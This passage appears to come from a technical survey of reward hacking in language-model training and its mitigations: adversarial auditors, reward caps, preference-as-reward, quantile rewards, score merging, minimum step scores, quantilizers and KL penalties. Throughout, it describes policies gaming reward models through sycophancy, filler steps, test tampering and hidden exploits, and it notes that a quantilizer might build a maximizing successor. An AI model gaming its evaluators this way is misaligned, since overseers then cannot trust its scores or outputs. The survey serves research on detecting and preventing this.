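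Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, try to catch such cases without a second reward model. They train a "Hacker" policy to get high scores from a frozen reward model, and an "Auditor" network to recognize the Hacker's responses from the reward model's internal features. The Auditor outputs a probability A that a response is genuine, and later training multiplies the reward model's score by A^γ. With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its score and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. This works only for positive scores, since multiplying a score of −2 by 0.04 would raise it to −0.08. Developers therefore have to set a meaningful zero point for the scores, which comparisons between responses don't provide.

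The following results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Training | Sycophantic answers | Coding tasks gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The fourth and fifth rows use the same adversarial data, so the Auditor contributed something that retraining did not. Even so, the policy gamed coding tasks almost five times as often as it did before training.

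Editing existing responses is an easier way to produce adversarial examples. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models on typos, word swaps chosen using the model's gradients, inserted sentences and small changes to the model's internal representation of the text. They then searched for edits that made a rejected response outscore the preferred one. The combined training cut the success rate of gradient-guided swaps from 95% to 65%. Swaps proposed by a separate language model, which were not used in training, needed more edits but still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%. In reinforcement learning with an 8-billion-parameter model under the stronger KL penalty, a Gemini judge preferred the responses produced with the adversarially trained reward model by 46% to 39%, with the rest ties.

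*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses the reward model's own scores to steer text generation towards its failures. It reports better robustness after adding a small proportion of these examples, about 5%, and acknowledges that the search may not generate every failure.

### Updating the reward model as the policy moves

Developers can also use the policy being trained as the adversary. In iterated training, they collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimize the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model that supplied the labels.

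In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence reached about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, ahead of using only the latest comparisons or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the successive reward models did not match this with the smaller models, but came close with the larger ones. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained with every design.

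A better reward model doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already learned to exploit a worse one. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the latest policy, it never recovered from overoptimization in the second round, partly because its responses had become too uniform for further training to improve. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model each time was the most reliable option.

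### Where the protection ends

An adversary can correct only the errors it finds. Suppose a language model produces a kind of response that the reward model overrates once in 10 million draws. Drawing 64 responses to each of 10,000 prompts gives about a 6% chance of seeing it at least once. Reinforcement learning may still reach it through small changes that each raise the score. Fixes for one kind of exploit also may not carry over to another. When Beigi and colleagues trained the Auditor on either sycophancy or overlong answers, it detected the other well but recognized gamed code at a rate close to chance.

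The contest is also hard to keep stable. If the Auditor improves too quickly, the Hacker gets no useful signal, and if it improves too slowly, it misses new exploits. Beigi and colleagues therefore update the Auditor only when the Hacker is evading it, keep old exploits in the training mix so that the Auditor doesn't forget them, and train the Hacker against a slowly changing copy of the Auditor. Even a stable contest may end badly, because the policy and the evaluator may settle on a new form of hacking that is merely better hidden, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns.

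New labels introduce new errors. Adv-RM treats a response as bad if the second reward model scores it very low, so it will mislabel an excellent response that the second model underrates. Iterated training repeats the annotators' biases in every round. PET's prediction loss preserves any score that the comparisons support, even a mistaken one. The simulated labels used by Wolf and colleagues, like those used by Gao and colleagues, do not include such errors.

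A more capable policy may also find exploits that the adversary missed. Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor before the final training run, arguing that ordinary optimization puts less pressure on it than the Hacker did. That is plausible when the policy and the Hacker start from the same model, as they did in these experiments. The adversaries in PET and Adv-RM were likewise about the same size as the policies trained afterwards, so the results don't show how well a hardened reward model would hold up against a much stronger policy.

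## Limiting how much a single scoring error can pay

Designers can limit how much a policy gains from each scoring error instead of searching for overrated responses and lowering their scores.

Suppose that 98.9% of a reference policy's responses to a prompt are ordinary, with a score and a true reward of 0. Another 1% are good, with a score and a true reward of 3. The last 0.1% are gibberish, which has a true reward of −1 but gets a score of 10. If training maximizes the expected score minus a KL penalty of weight τ, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(score/τ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. At τ = 1, the multiplier for gibberish is about 22,000, so gibberish makes up 95% of the trained policy's output.

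### Caps and saturating scores

The simplest remedy is to cap every score at 3. This lowers the multiplier for gibberish to 20, so gibberish makes up 1.7% of the output and good responses make up 17%. In general, if scores lie between 0 and B, the KL divergence cannot exceed B/τ. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a bound of this form in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*.

The cap must be close to the highest scores that good responses get. In the example, a cap of 5 lets gibberish reach 11%, while a cap of 1 limits good responses to 2.7%. Because comparison data don't set a zero point for the scores, the same cap can be strict on one prompt and loose on another.

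Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, therefore measure each score against that of a reference response to the same prompt:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − reference score))

This reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that an annotator prefers the new response, hence the name preference as reward (PAR). A lead of 3 over the reference response gives a reward of 0.95, and a lead of 10 gives almost exactly 1, so the last seven points add less than 0.05. Errors near the middle of the curve can still raise the reward substantially. Overrating an ordinary response by 3 points raises its reward from 0.5 to 0.95.

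Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO for one pass through the data, using several versions of the reward. A language-model judge then compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's, with an adjustment for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
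| Logarithm of a sigmoid centred on a high reference score | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because the cap rose with the running mean as the policy's scores increased. In a separate test, a fixed cap did reduce reward hacking.

Anyone who stops training early will benefit less from PAR than the table suggests. Fu and colleagues report that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run and mainly extends the period in which the policy stays good. In further tests with four base models, three deteriorated under ordinary PPO but not with PAR. The fourth did not collapse with either reward.

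PAR also helped less under group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Fu and colleagues attribute much of its benefit to stabilizing the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict rewards and that GRPO doesn't use. Another possible reason is that GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt and usually dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one response outscores seven equal ones, it gets the same advantage whether the gap is 0.04 or 4, so the division can undo a cap on scores. With two responses, the advantages depend only on which one scored higher, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. In image generation, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) traces reward hacking to this magnification of tiny score differences.

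Capping also discards real differences between good responses. Wang and colleagues find that, when the scores are correct, the best reward function under a cap B gives B to every response above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. Suppose a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user values them at 1 and 2. Training on those values at τ = 1 raises the neutral answer's share to 23%, whereas training on rewards of 0 and 3 raises it to 69%. However, a scoring error that lifts a bad response over the threshold gives that response the full reward B.

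One experiment used a smoothed threshold to steer an 8-billion-parameter model's choice of words. The unsteered model's average score was 2.95. With one steering method, the average was 3.10 without a cap, 2.96 with a plain cap and 3.37 with the smoothed threshold. The same reward model guided and scored the responses, so these figures can't be used to detect reward hacking. GPT-4 rated the responses produced with the threshold better than or equal to the uncapped ones about two thirds of the time.

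All these caps apply to one response at a time, so a policy can still receive the maximum reward on every prompt. A bounded-loss market maker instead limits the total that participants can win from it.

### Quantiles under the reference policy

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) replaces each score with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If 99% of those responses score 3 or lower, a score of 3 has a quantile of 0.99, and raising the score to 50 adds at most 0.01. *InfAlign* (2024) shows that any strictly increasing change to the raw scores does not change the quantiles, so the reward model's arbitrary scale and zero point no longer matter.

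If ties are negligible, the reference policy's own quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The constant that rescales the best policy's probabilities is then the average of e^(q/τ) over that range:

Z = τ (e^(1/τ) − 1)

With raw scores, this constant, Z, is very hard to estimate because rare high scores dominate it. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples for normally distributed scores and τ = 0.1. An exact value of Z gives a target probability for each response, and they train the policy to match those targets by ordinary regression.

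The formula also limits the damage from a rare error. The largest multiplier is e^(1/τ)/Z, which is about 1/τ. At τ = 0.1, no response can become more than about 10 times as probable, whereas arbitrary scores between 0 and 1 allow a factor of 22,000. Quantiles are safer because a tenth of the reference policy's responses always have quantiles above 0.9, so the increase in probability is spread across all of them. If gibberish makes up 0.1% of the reference policy's responses, its share can rise to only about 1%.

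Training still amplifies common errors. If overrated responses make up the top-scoring 5% of the reference policy's output, their share rises to 39% at τ = 0.1 and 99% at τ = 0.01. Matrenok and colleagues got most of their best models with very weak penalties such as τ = 0.003, at which even the rare gibberish could reach 28% of the output.

They compared the method with DPO and two other algorithms, training 225 models with each. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the method on one dataset won 50.6% of length-adjusted chat comparisons, against 46.3% to 49.2% for the alternatives. Trained on another dataset, it won 49.8%, against 39.4% to 47.0%. With a Mistral model, the method matched or barely beat the best alternative. On programming problems, solutions passed 32.7% of test cases after training with the method, compared with 30.2% after DPO and 20.9% before training. These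 results show that training with quantiles can produce a competitive policy, but not how much reward hacking it prevents, because the tests didn't track a separate true reward as optimization increased.

In practice, the quantiles are rough estimates. The best chat models used only one or three reference responses per prompt, and with one, the estimated quantile can only be 0 or 1. Even 30 reference responses are too few to estimate high quantiles accurately. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calculates that with 30, a response whose true quantile is 0.99 has a 74% chance of getting the maximum estimate.

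Quantiles also lose information as the policy improves, since most of its responses eventually beat nearly everything the reference policy writes. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference policy between rounds of training, but each update resets the limit. At τ = 0.1, the share of gibberish could rise from 0.1% to 1% in the first round, 9% in the second and 61% in the third.

### What best-of-N ignores

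PAR and exact quantiles keep responses in the same order, and best-of-N uses only that order, as *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) notes. In the gibberish example, best-of-1,000 selects gibberish 63% of the time with either raw scores or PAR. Under a KL penalty, however, switching to PAR makes a large difference. If we set τ to 0.15, so that PAR raises good responses to the same 17% as the cap did, gibberish makes up only 2.3% of the output.

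*Whether or Where?* (2026) expresses the expected true reward of the best-of-N winner as that of a response at a random quantile of the evaluator's scores. This quantile averages N/(N + 1), or about 0.99 for N = 100. If true reward falls among the highest-scoring responses, increasing N eventually lowers the winner's expected true reward. No strictly increasing transform of the scores can prevent this, because it leaves their ranking unchanged.

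A hard cap can help by creating ties. With the cap at 3, gibberish ties with the good responses, which are ten times as common, so breaking ties at random selects gibberish only 9% of the time. With the cap at 5, gibberish alone gets the top score again, and the rate at which it is selected returns to 63%. Quantilizers, which choose at random among the top-scoring options, benefit from ties in the same way.

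### Merging scores that are too close to call

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) also aim for ties in *Discretizing Reward Models*. They call a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good responses. For example, a model asked to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019 could correctly answer Novak Djokovic (men's singles) or Robert Farah (men's doubles). One popular reward model scored these answers −1.3 and −19.3. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year.

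A reward model can be oversensitive even if it ranks every better response above every worse one. Suppose good responses score between 0.6 and 1.4 depending on their style, and bad ones score between −0.4 and 0.4. Every good response scores higher than every bad one, but a policy that already gives good responses can still gain up to 0.8 by changing its style. Giving all good responses the same score removes that incentive.

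Viswanathan and colleagues merge scores as follows:

1. They score each response four times, randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's units each time, and use the spread of the four scores as an estimate of its noise.
2. For each pair of responses to a prompt, they calculate the probability that the two scores really differ by less than a chosen margin.
3. They group the responses so that this probability is high, for example above 80%, for every pair in a group.
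4. They rank the groups by average score and use the rank as the reward.

A response with an absurdly high score usually ends up in a group of its own, but it ranks only one place above the next group.

One experiment used a reward model trained on a mix of preferences, 80% for following instructions and 20% for hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores hedged more and more and followed instructions less well. Merging scores reduced the hedging and preserved instruction following. Clipping worked when only 10% of the preferences concerned hedging but failed badly at 20%.

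They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with four public reward models, two KL penalties and three benchmarks. Merging improved 10 of the 24 results by more than one standard deviation, and they count none of the other 14 as significantly worse. That test is lenient because each setting had only three runs. In one setting, average accuracy on mathematics fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because a single run failed. The largest gains came with a reward model whose raw scores often ruined the policy. With that reward model and the stronger KL penalty, merging raised accuracy on mathematics from 20.8% to 45.1%, but the Llama model had scored 47.2% before training.

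Merging weakens the learning signal. If all the responses to a prompt fall into one group, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Merging can also hide real differences. On a benchmark with several correct answers per question, one reward model ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one for 99.0% of questions before merging and 74.5% after. For another, the share fell from 83.3% to 35.3%.

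### Sums and minima over steps

Some reward models score each step of a solution, and the rule for combining those scores can let a solution gain repeatedly from small scoring errors. Suppose one solution has three sound steps that score 0.9 each. Another has nine filler steps that also score 0.9 each and one wrong step that scores 0.1.

| Solution | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Three sound steps | 2.7 | 0.9 |
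| Nine filler steps and one wrong step | 8.2 | 0.1 |

If scores are positive, adding a step always raises the sum, so padding pays without limit. Adding a step can never raise the minimum.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe this padding in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. When they added summed step scores to a reward for correct answers, their 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to write long strings of pointless steps, some just one word or an emoji. One solution scored a total of 146. One of their remedies subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.9, the sound solution gets 0 and the padded one gets −0.8. Their other remedy rewards the difference between neighbouring steps' scores, so the intermediate scores cancel in the sum.

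Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, use the minimum step score. Each step up to and including the worst one gets credit equal to the worst step's score, and later steps get none. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that averaged 39.5% on five benchmarks before this training. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and the average had dropped to about 30% by step 80. With the minimum, the average reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on verified answers alone.

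Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%, but nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark of 40 problems. The clearer benefit was more stable training. With step scores alone, reward hacking returned at about training step 270, when the model began to give empty or irrelevant responses such as "Thank you." The reward model gave these responses high scores because it judged each step without information about whether more would follow. Using the minimum step score may even encourage such short responses, because each extra step can lower the score.

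For the same reason, one false low score can ruin a sound solution's score. If each sound step independently has a 5% chance of wrongly getting a low score from the reward model, a three-step solution has a 14% chance of at least one such error, and a 20-step solution has a 64% chance. In the example, lowering one sound step's score to 0.1 reduces that solution's sum from 2.7 to 1.9, but reduces its minimum to 0.1, the same as the padded solution's.

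Partial credit would soften this penalty, but it can reward padding again. *Cliff* (2026) gives credit for the steps before a solution's first mistake, so a wrong solution could get more credit by adding filler before the mistake. By the paper's calculation, ruling this out entirely would require making the credit for wrong solutions very small, and its main experiments set the relevant weight to zero. Another option is to withdraw step rewards during training. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent kept gathering evidence to collect step rewards but often stopped before producing a result. Phasing those rewards out between updates 20 and 30 brought its average score on three types of task to 0.568, barely above the 0.559 it achieved without step rewards.

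## Choosing at random among the top-scoring actions

Caps and quantiles change the scores, but the system still picks whatever scores highest. A quantilizer keeps the original scores and chooses at random among the top-scoring actions. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in *Quantilizers* (2016) while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

A quantilizer needs a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one, and a number q between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions by proxy score and keeps the highest-ranked actions whose base probabilities add up to q. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.01, it draws from the top 1% of the base distribution. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0, it comes to pick the highest-scoring action that the base distribution can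 produce.

### The guarantee

Dropping the lower-ranked actions multiplies the probability of each remaining one by at most 1/q. Now let every action have a hidden cost, meaning harm that the score leaves out. The cost can be zero but not negative. Multiplying each action's cost by its probability and adding up gives

expected hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost of the base distribution

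A quantilizer limits the risk of harmful actions without anyone having to know which actions are harmful. If actions sampled from the base distribution delete a user's files once in 10,000 tasks, a 0.01-quantilizer deletes them at most once in 100, even if deletion gets the highest score and a maximizer would therefore choose it every time.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy that guarantees this limit for every possible hidden cost has a higher expected proxy score than the quantilizer, as MIRI's *New paper* reports. To guarantee the limit, a strategy can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, because the whole cost might fall on that action. We get the highest expected score under this cap by giving the top-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what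 the quantilizer does. A designer who knows something about the hidden costs may be able to do better.

Adding an imitation bonus to the score doesn't give the same protection. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) points out that an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of score and imitation still commits to a single action. If the base distribution is uniform over a million actions, always taking one of them makes it a million times as likely. Penalties on KL or chi-squared divergence keep some randomness, but they are looser limits because they restrict an average over actions rather than each action separately.

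### Best-of-N has the same kind of bound

An engineer can build a quantilizer by drawing M responses from the base distribution and choosing at random among the k that score highest. A response with base probability p appears p × M times on average, and each copy has at most a 1/k chance of being chosen. Its final probability is therefore at most p × M/k, which is the quantilizer's bound with q = k/M. Choosing among the top 10 of 1,000 responses, for example, makes any response at most 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

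Best-of-N is the case where k = 1, so it can make no response more than N times as likely as before. A 0.01-quantilizer has the same worst-case factor as best-of-100 but always picks from the base distribution's top 1%, which best-of-100 misses in 37% of cases. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the largest probability ratio to show that the KL divergence from the base distribution is at most log N, or 4.6 nats for N = 100.

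Drawing more responses in best-of-N loosens the bound. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that a well-chosen N can give the best achievable regret, but only under a strict form of coverage that depends on the largest probability ratio. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds the optimizer's curse in robot control as well: as N grows, selection increasingly favours actions with over-optimistic scores. A quantilizer's bound doesn't loosen when q is fixed, because k grows along with M and the factor stays the same.

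### Which way the scores can be wrong

The guarantee so far assumes that the score never underestimates an action. Carey drops this assumption by writing the true reward as the proxy score plus a hidden part, which is negative for overestimates and positive for underestimates. Carey takes the base distribution from human demonstrations and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k over them, reasoning that a teacher who leaves something out of the stated goal will show it in the demonstrations. Carey then asks which strategy guarantees the highest true reward under these conditions.

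If overestimates have no limit but underestimates never exceed c, quantilization has the best guarantee:

average true reward ≥ average score − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q

Suppose the base distribution's scores range evenly from 0 to 1, k is 0.01 and c is zero. A q-quantilizer has an average score of 1 − q/2, so it guarantees 1 − q/2 − 0.01/q. The guarantee is highest at q = 0.14, where it equals 0.86, compared with 0.49 for imitation and no guarantee for a full maximizer.

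Even small underestimates weaken this result a lot. With c = 0.1, the guarantee at q = 0.14 drops to 0.25, because underestimates of many common actions can offset a huge overestimate of a rare one in the average. The best choice is then q = 0.47, which guarantees 0.63.

If instead overestimates never exceed c but underestimates have no limit, either full optimization or imitation gives the best guarantee, and no quantilizer between them does better. Optimization guarantees the highest score minus c, and imitation guarantees the average base score minus k. In the example, imitation guarantees 0.49, while optimization guarantees 0.8 if c is 0.2 but only 0.2 if c is 0.8.

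If neither kind of error has a limit, only exact imitation is safe. Suppose people take actions A and B equally often, and the hidden part is −1,000 for A and +1,000 for B. The hidden part averages zero, so the demonstrations meet Carey's condition. But an agent that takes A 60% of the time loses 200 on average, and the loss grows without limit as the hidden values grow. This case may be the realistic one for actions with far-reaching consequences. MIRI likewise reports that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

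### Three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three games with flawed proxies.

| Game | Proxy score | Intended goal | What reinforcement learning produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | The car stayed on the right-hand hill |
| One-legged robot | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward | The robot leaned forward and fell over |
| Video pinball | Points | Points without trapping the ball | The player trapped the ball between two bumpers |

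Each quantilizer learned to copy the human recordings with the highest proxy scores, while an imitator learned from all the recordings. In every game, the quantilizers got more true reward than agents trained by reinforcement learning on the proxy.

The quantilizers did less well against imitation. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer clearly beat the imitator at controlling the robot, but larger values of q brought little improvement. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The pinball result is the most disappointing because it comes from the only one of the three games where the guarantee applies (trapping the ball can only lower the true reward). Carey notes that the quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution and copied their targets imperfectly. A shortage of data probably contributed, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about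 four games, compared with about 38 of the robot task's 3,835 recordings.

### Repeated choices

An agent that acts many times can quantilize each step separately or the whole sequence at once. Suppose the base distribution chooses evenly among ten actions at each of ten steps, and emptying a customer's bank account requires the top-scoring action every time. The base distribution would do this about once in 10 billion attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer that works step by step always takes the top-scoring action, so it empties the account every time. Each step multiplies the probability by 10, so ten steps multiply it by 10^10. Quantilizing whole sequences at q = 0.1 would keep the probability at or below one in a billion.

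Quantilizing step by step is safe enough if the total hidden harm is the sum of the harm from each step and earlier actions don't affect later steps. The expected total then rises at most tenfold. The danger comes from combinations, such as lines of code that are harmless separately but together make a virus.

Quantilizing whole sequences keeps the original bound, but the agent has to score complete plans before acting, which requires a simulator or a good model of the world. The agent also gains less at each step, because a total factor of 10 spread evenly over ten steps allows a factor of only 1.26 per step.

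Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study an agent that moves between states, a few of which report false rewards. Their agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose that m of the S states are corrupt, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and high rewards are common (for example, at least half the states are worth 0.5 or more). With the best choice of δ, the average loss per step is then at most

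1 − (1 − √(m/S))²

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, this is about 0.06.

The experiments used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. An ordinary learning agent got stuck on the false tile and averaged a true reward of about 0.03 at most. With four goal tiles, the quantilizing agent averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on δ, which is close to the 0.72 expected from a random choice among the five high-reward tiles. With one goal tile, it averaged 0.05 to 0.38. Randomizing reduced the average loss, but results varied widely between runs because an agent that happened to pick the false tile stayed there and earned almost no true reward.

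In most tasks an agent can't collect reward by staying in one place, so it has to choose among policies. Everitt and colleagues explain that picking at random among high-scoring policies may not help, because the top policies may all be different ways of reaching the same corrupt state. They propose choosing among policies that get their reward from separate sets of states, but describe this solution as unsuitable for practical use.

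A variant called quantilal control is easier to compute. It attaches the hidden cost to individual states and assumes that the cost averages at most η under a reference policy. It then looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − η × (largest ratio, over all states, of the policy's time in a state to the reference policy's)

The ratio appears because, in the worst case, all the harm occurs in the state whose share of time has grown most. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time in that state, the new policy spends 20%, and η is 0.01, the penalty is 0.2. When there are finitely many states and the agent knows how its actions affect them, linear programming can find the best policy in polynomial time, so the problem is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. But covering harm from combinations of steps would require each state to record the relevant history,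 which can make the number of states enormous.

### Finding a base distribution and a value for q

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, ask where a trusted base distribution would come from. A learned model of human behaviour is one candidate, but the bound then depends on the model's probabilities, not on people's. If people take an action once in a million times and the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand, a 0.01-quantilizer may take it one time in ten. A very accurate model can also be a problem, because if it predicts a person's next action with near certainty, the quantilizer has almost nothing to choose from.

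For a language model, the reference policy can serve as the base distribution, and developers can sample from it to estimate how often it fails. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 responses, they need about 30,000 failure-free responses. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer can fail up to 100 times as often as the base distribution, so this test shows only that the quantilizer fails less than once in 100 responses. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 would take about 3 million failure-free responses from the base distribution.

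Demski and Garrabrant note that if the scores overestimate the base distribution's actions by at most c on average, a quantilizer's average overestimate is at most c/q. A designer who can tolerate an average overestimate of r therefore sets q to c/r. But c is hard to estimate, and a wrong estimate can lead to much worse actions. In the earlier example, 98.9% of responses are worth 0, 1% are good and worth 3, and 0.1% are gibberish, which is worth −1 but scores 10.

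| q | Share of gibberish | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 1.1% | 9% | 3.64 | 2.64 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 6.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10.00 | −1.00 |

Lowering q to 1.1% improves the true reward about ninetyfold, but lowering it further erases the gain while the score keeps rising. Demski and Garrabrant caution that a designer can keep lowering q for apparently better performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

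In some tasks, no value of q works well because every high-scoring action is harmful. Suppose a programming task is impossible, but 2% of the base policy's attempts pass the tests by tampering with them. A 0.01-quantilizer will tamper every time. The bound allows this, since 100 times 2% is more than 1. Any failure that is more common than q under the base distribution can account for every action the quantilizer chooses.

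Accepting lower scores helps if solutions that do the intended task score nearly as well as solutions that exploit the scoring. Everitt and colleagues mention a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle and collect points without finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent that accepted the lower score could have chosen from many winning policies. An agent able to tamper with its own reward signal might have to give up a much larger share of its score.

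### Bits of choice, successors and lost performance

Some critics regard a quantilizer as just a weak maximizer. A few hundred random draws almost always include an action from the top 1%, and picking out one of them takes about eight bits. More generally, a q-quantilizer scores about as well as a maximizer limited to log₂(1/q) bits of choice, to within a constant number of bits. The critics argue that if restricting a powerful system to a few bits of output isn't a satisfactory safety measure, then quantilization isn't either.

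This comparison covers scores but not harm. The limited maximizer can use its bits to select any plan with a short description, however strange, while a quantilizer can't make a plan more than 1/q times as likely as its base distribution does. The two are equivalent only if the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions, and a distribution of human actions might not. The comparison still shows how quickly the protection weakens, because each additional bit doubles the hidden harm that the bound allows.

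A capable agent might also build a successor that maximizes. Demski and Garrabrant say that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. MIRI responds to this kind of worry by arguing that handing decisions to a maximizer would be bizarre under a suitable base distribution, so a quantilizer would be unlikely to do it. That depends on whose behaviour the base distribution describes. AI engineers train optimizers all the time, and a quantilizer based on their work could easily do the same.

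*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects quantilizers to lose too much performance to be worth using, because they restrict all of an agent's planning, not only the dangerous part. Best-of-N has the same kind of bound and is widely used, so the loss is evidently acceptable for some purposes. But the bound limits good actions as much as bad ones. If the base policy finds a proof once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer finds it at most once in 10,000. Developers could train a more capable base policy first, but training it against the same flawed evaluator would reset the bound, just as updating the reference policy does with quantile rewards.

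## Penalties for moving away from a reference policy

A quantilizer puts a hard limit of 1/q on how much more likely any response can become. The usual KL penalty is softer, because it lets the policy move any distance from the reference policy at a price. Training maximizes

average proxy score − τ × KL(policy, reference policy)

The earlier examples relied on the formula for the best policy π*:

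π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(score(y)/τ) / Z

Here π_ref is the reference policy, and Z is the average of e^(score/τ) over its responses. Solving the formula for the score, as in the derivation of RPO, and substituting the result into the objective gives τ log Z − τ KL(π, π*) for any policy π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π matches π*, so π* is the best policy.

The penalty averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the policy's responses, so even a huge increase in a response's probability adds little if the response stays rare. Making a response ten million times as probable, from one in a billion to 1%, adds only about 0.15 nats, because the logarithm is about 16 and is weighted by 1%. The penalty also doesn't depend on whether the scores are right. Moving towards gibberish incurs the same penalty as moving equally far towards excellent answers, and PET's policies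 moved more than 100 nats without collapsing once the scores were pessimistic.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty is enough to make a flawed score safe to optimize. It treats the proxy score as the true reward plus an error, and shows that the answer depends heavily on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for any a > 0, for example as 1/t³. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like normally distributed noise.

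Suppose the true reward and the error are independent and normal, with variances s² and e². Under the best policy, the average true reward rises by s²/τ and the average error by e²/τ. Weakening the penalty therefore always raises the average true reward, which accounts for s²/(s² + e²) of the combined increase, the same shrinkage fraction as before. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as τ approaches zero.

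For heavy-tailed scores, they construct a policy that gets around the penalty:

1. Choose a high threshold t and a target gain c.
2. Raise the combined probability of all responses that score above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities the same.
3. Scale down the other responses to make room.

The favoured responses score more than t and appear c/t of the time, so for large t they add at least about c to the average score. The KL divergence from the reference policy is at most about (c/t) × log(1/P), where P is the reference policy's probability of scoring above t. If the reference policy's scores have a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases. The table shows the KL divergence for a gain of at least 10 points.

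| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | Cost if P = 1/t³ | Cost if P = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10.0 nats |

If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can't rise noticeably at such a small divergence. A policy can therefore raise its score as much as we like with almost no KL divergence and almost no increase in true reward. In the formula for the best policy, Z is infinite for every τ, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

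The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Capping the scores rules them out, but a cap can be harmful if the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If its developers clipped the profits used as its reward, the agent would have no reason to consider huge gains or losses.

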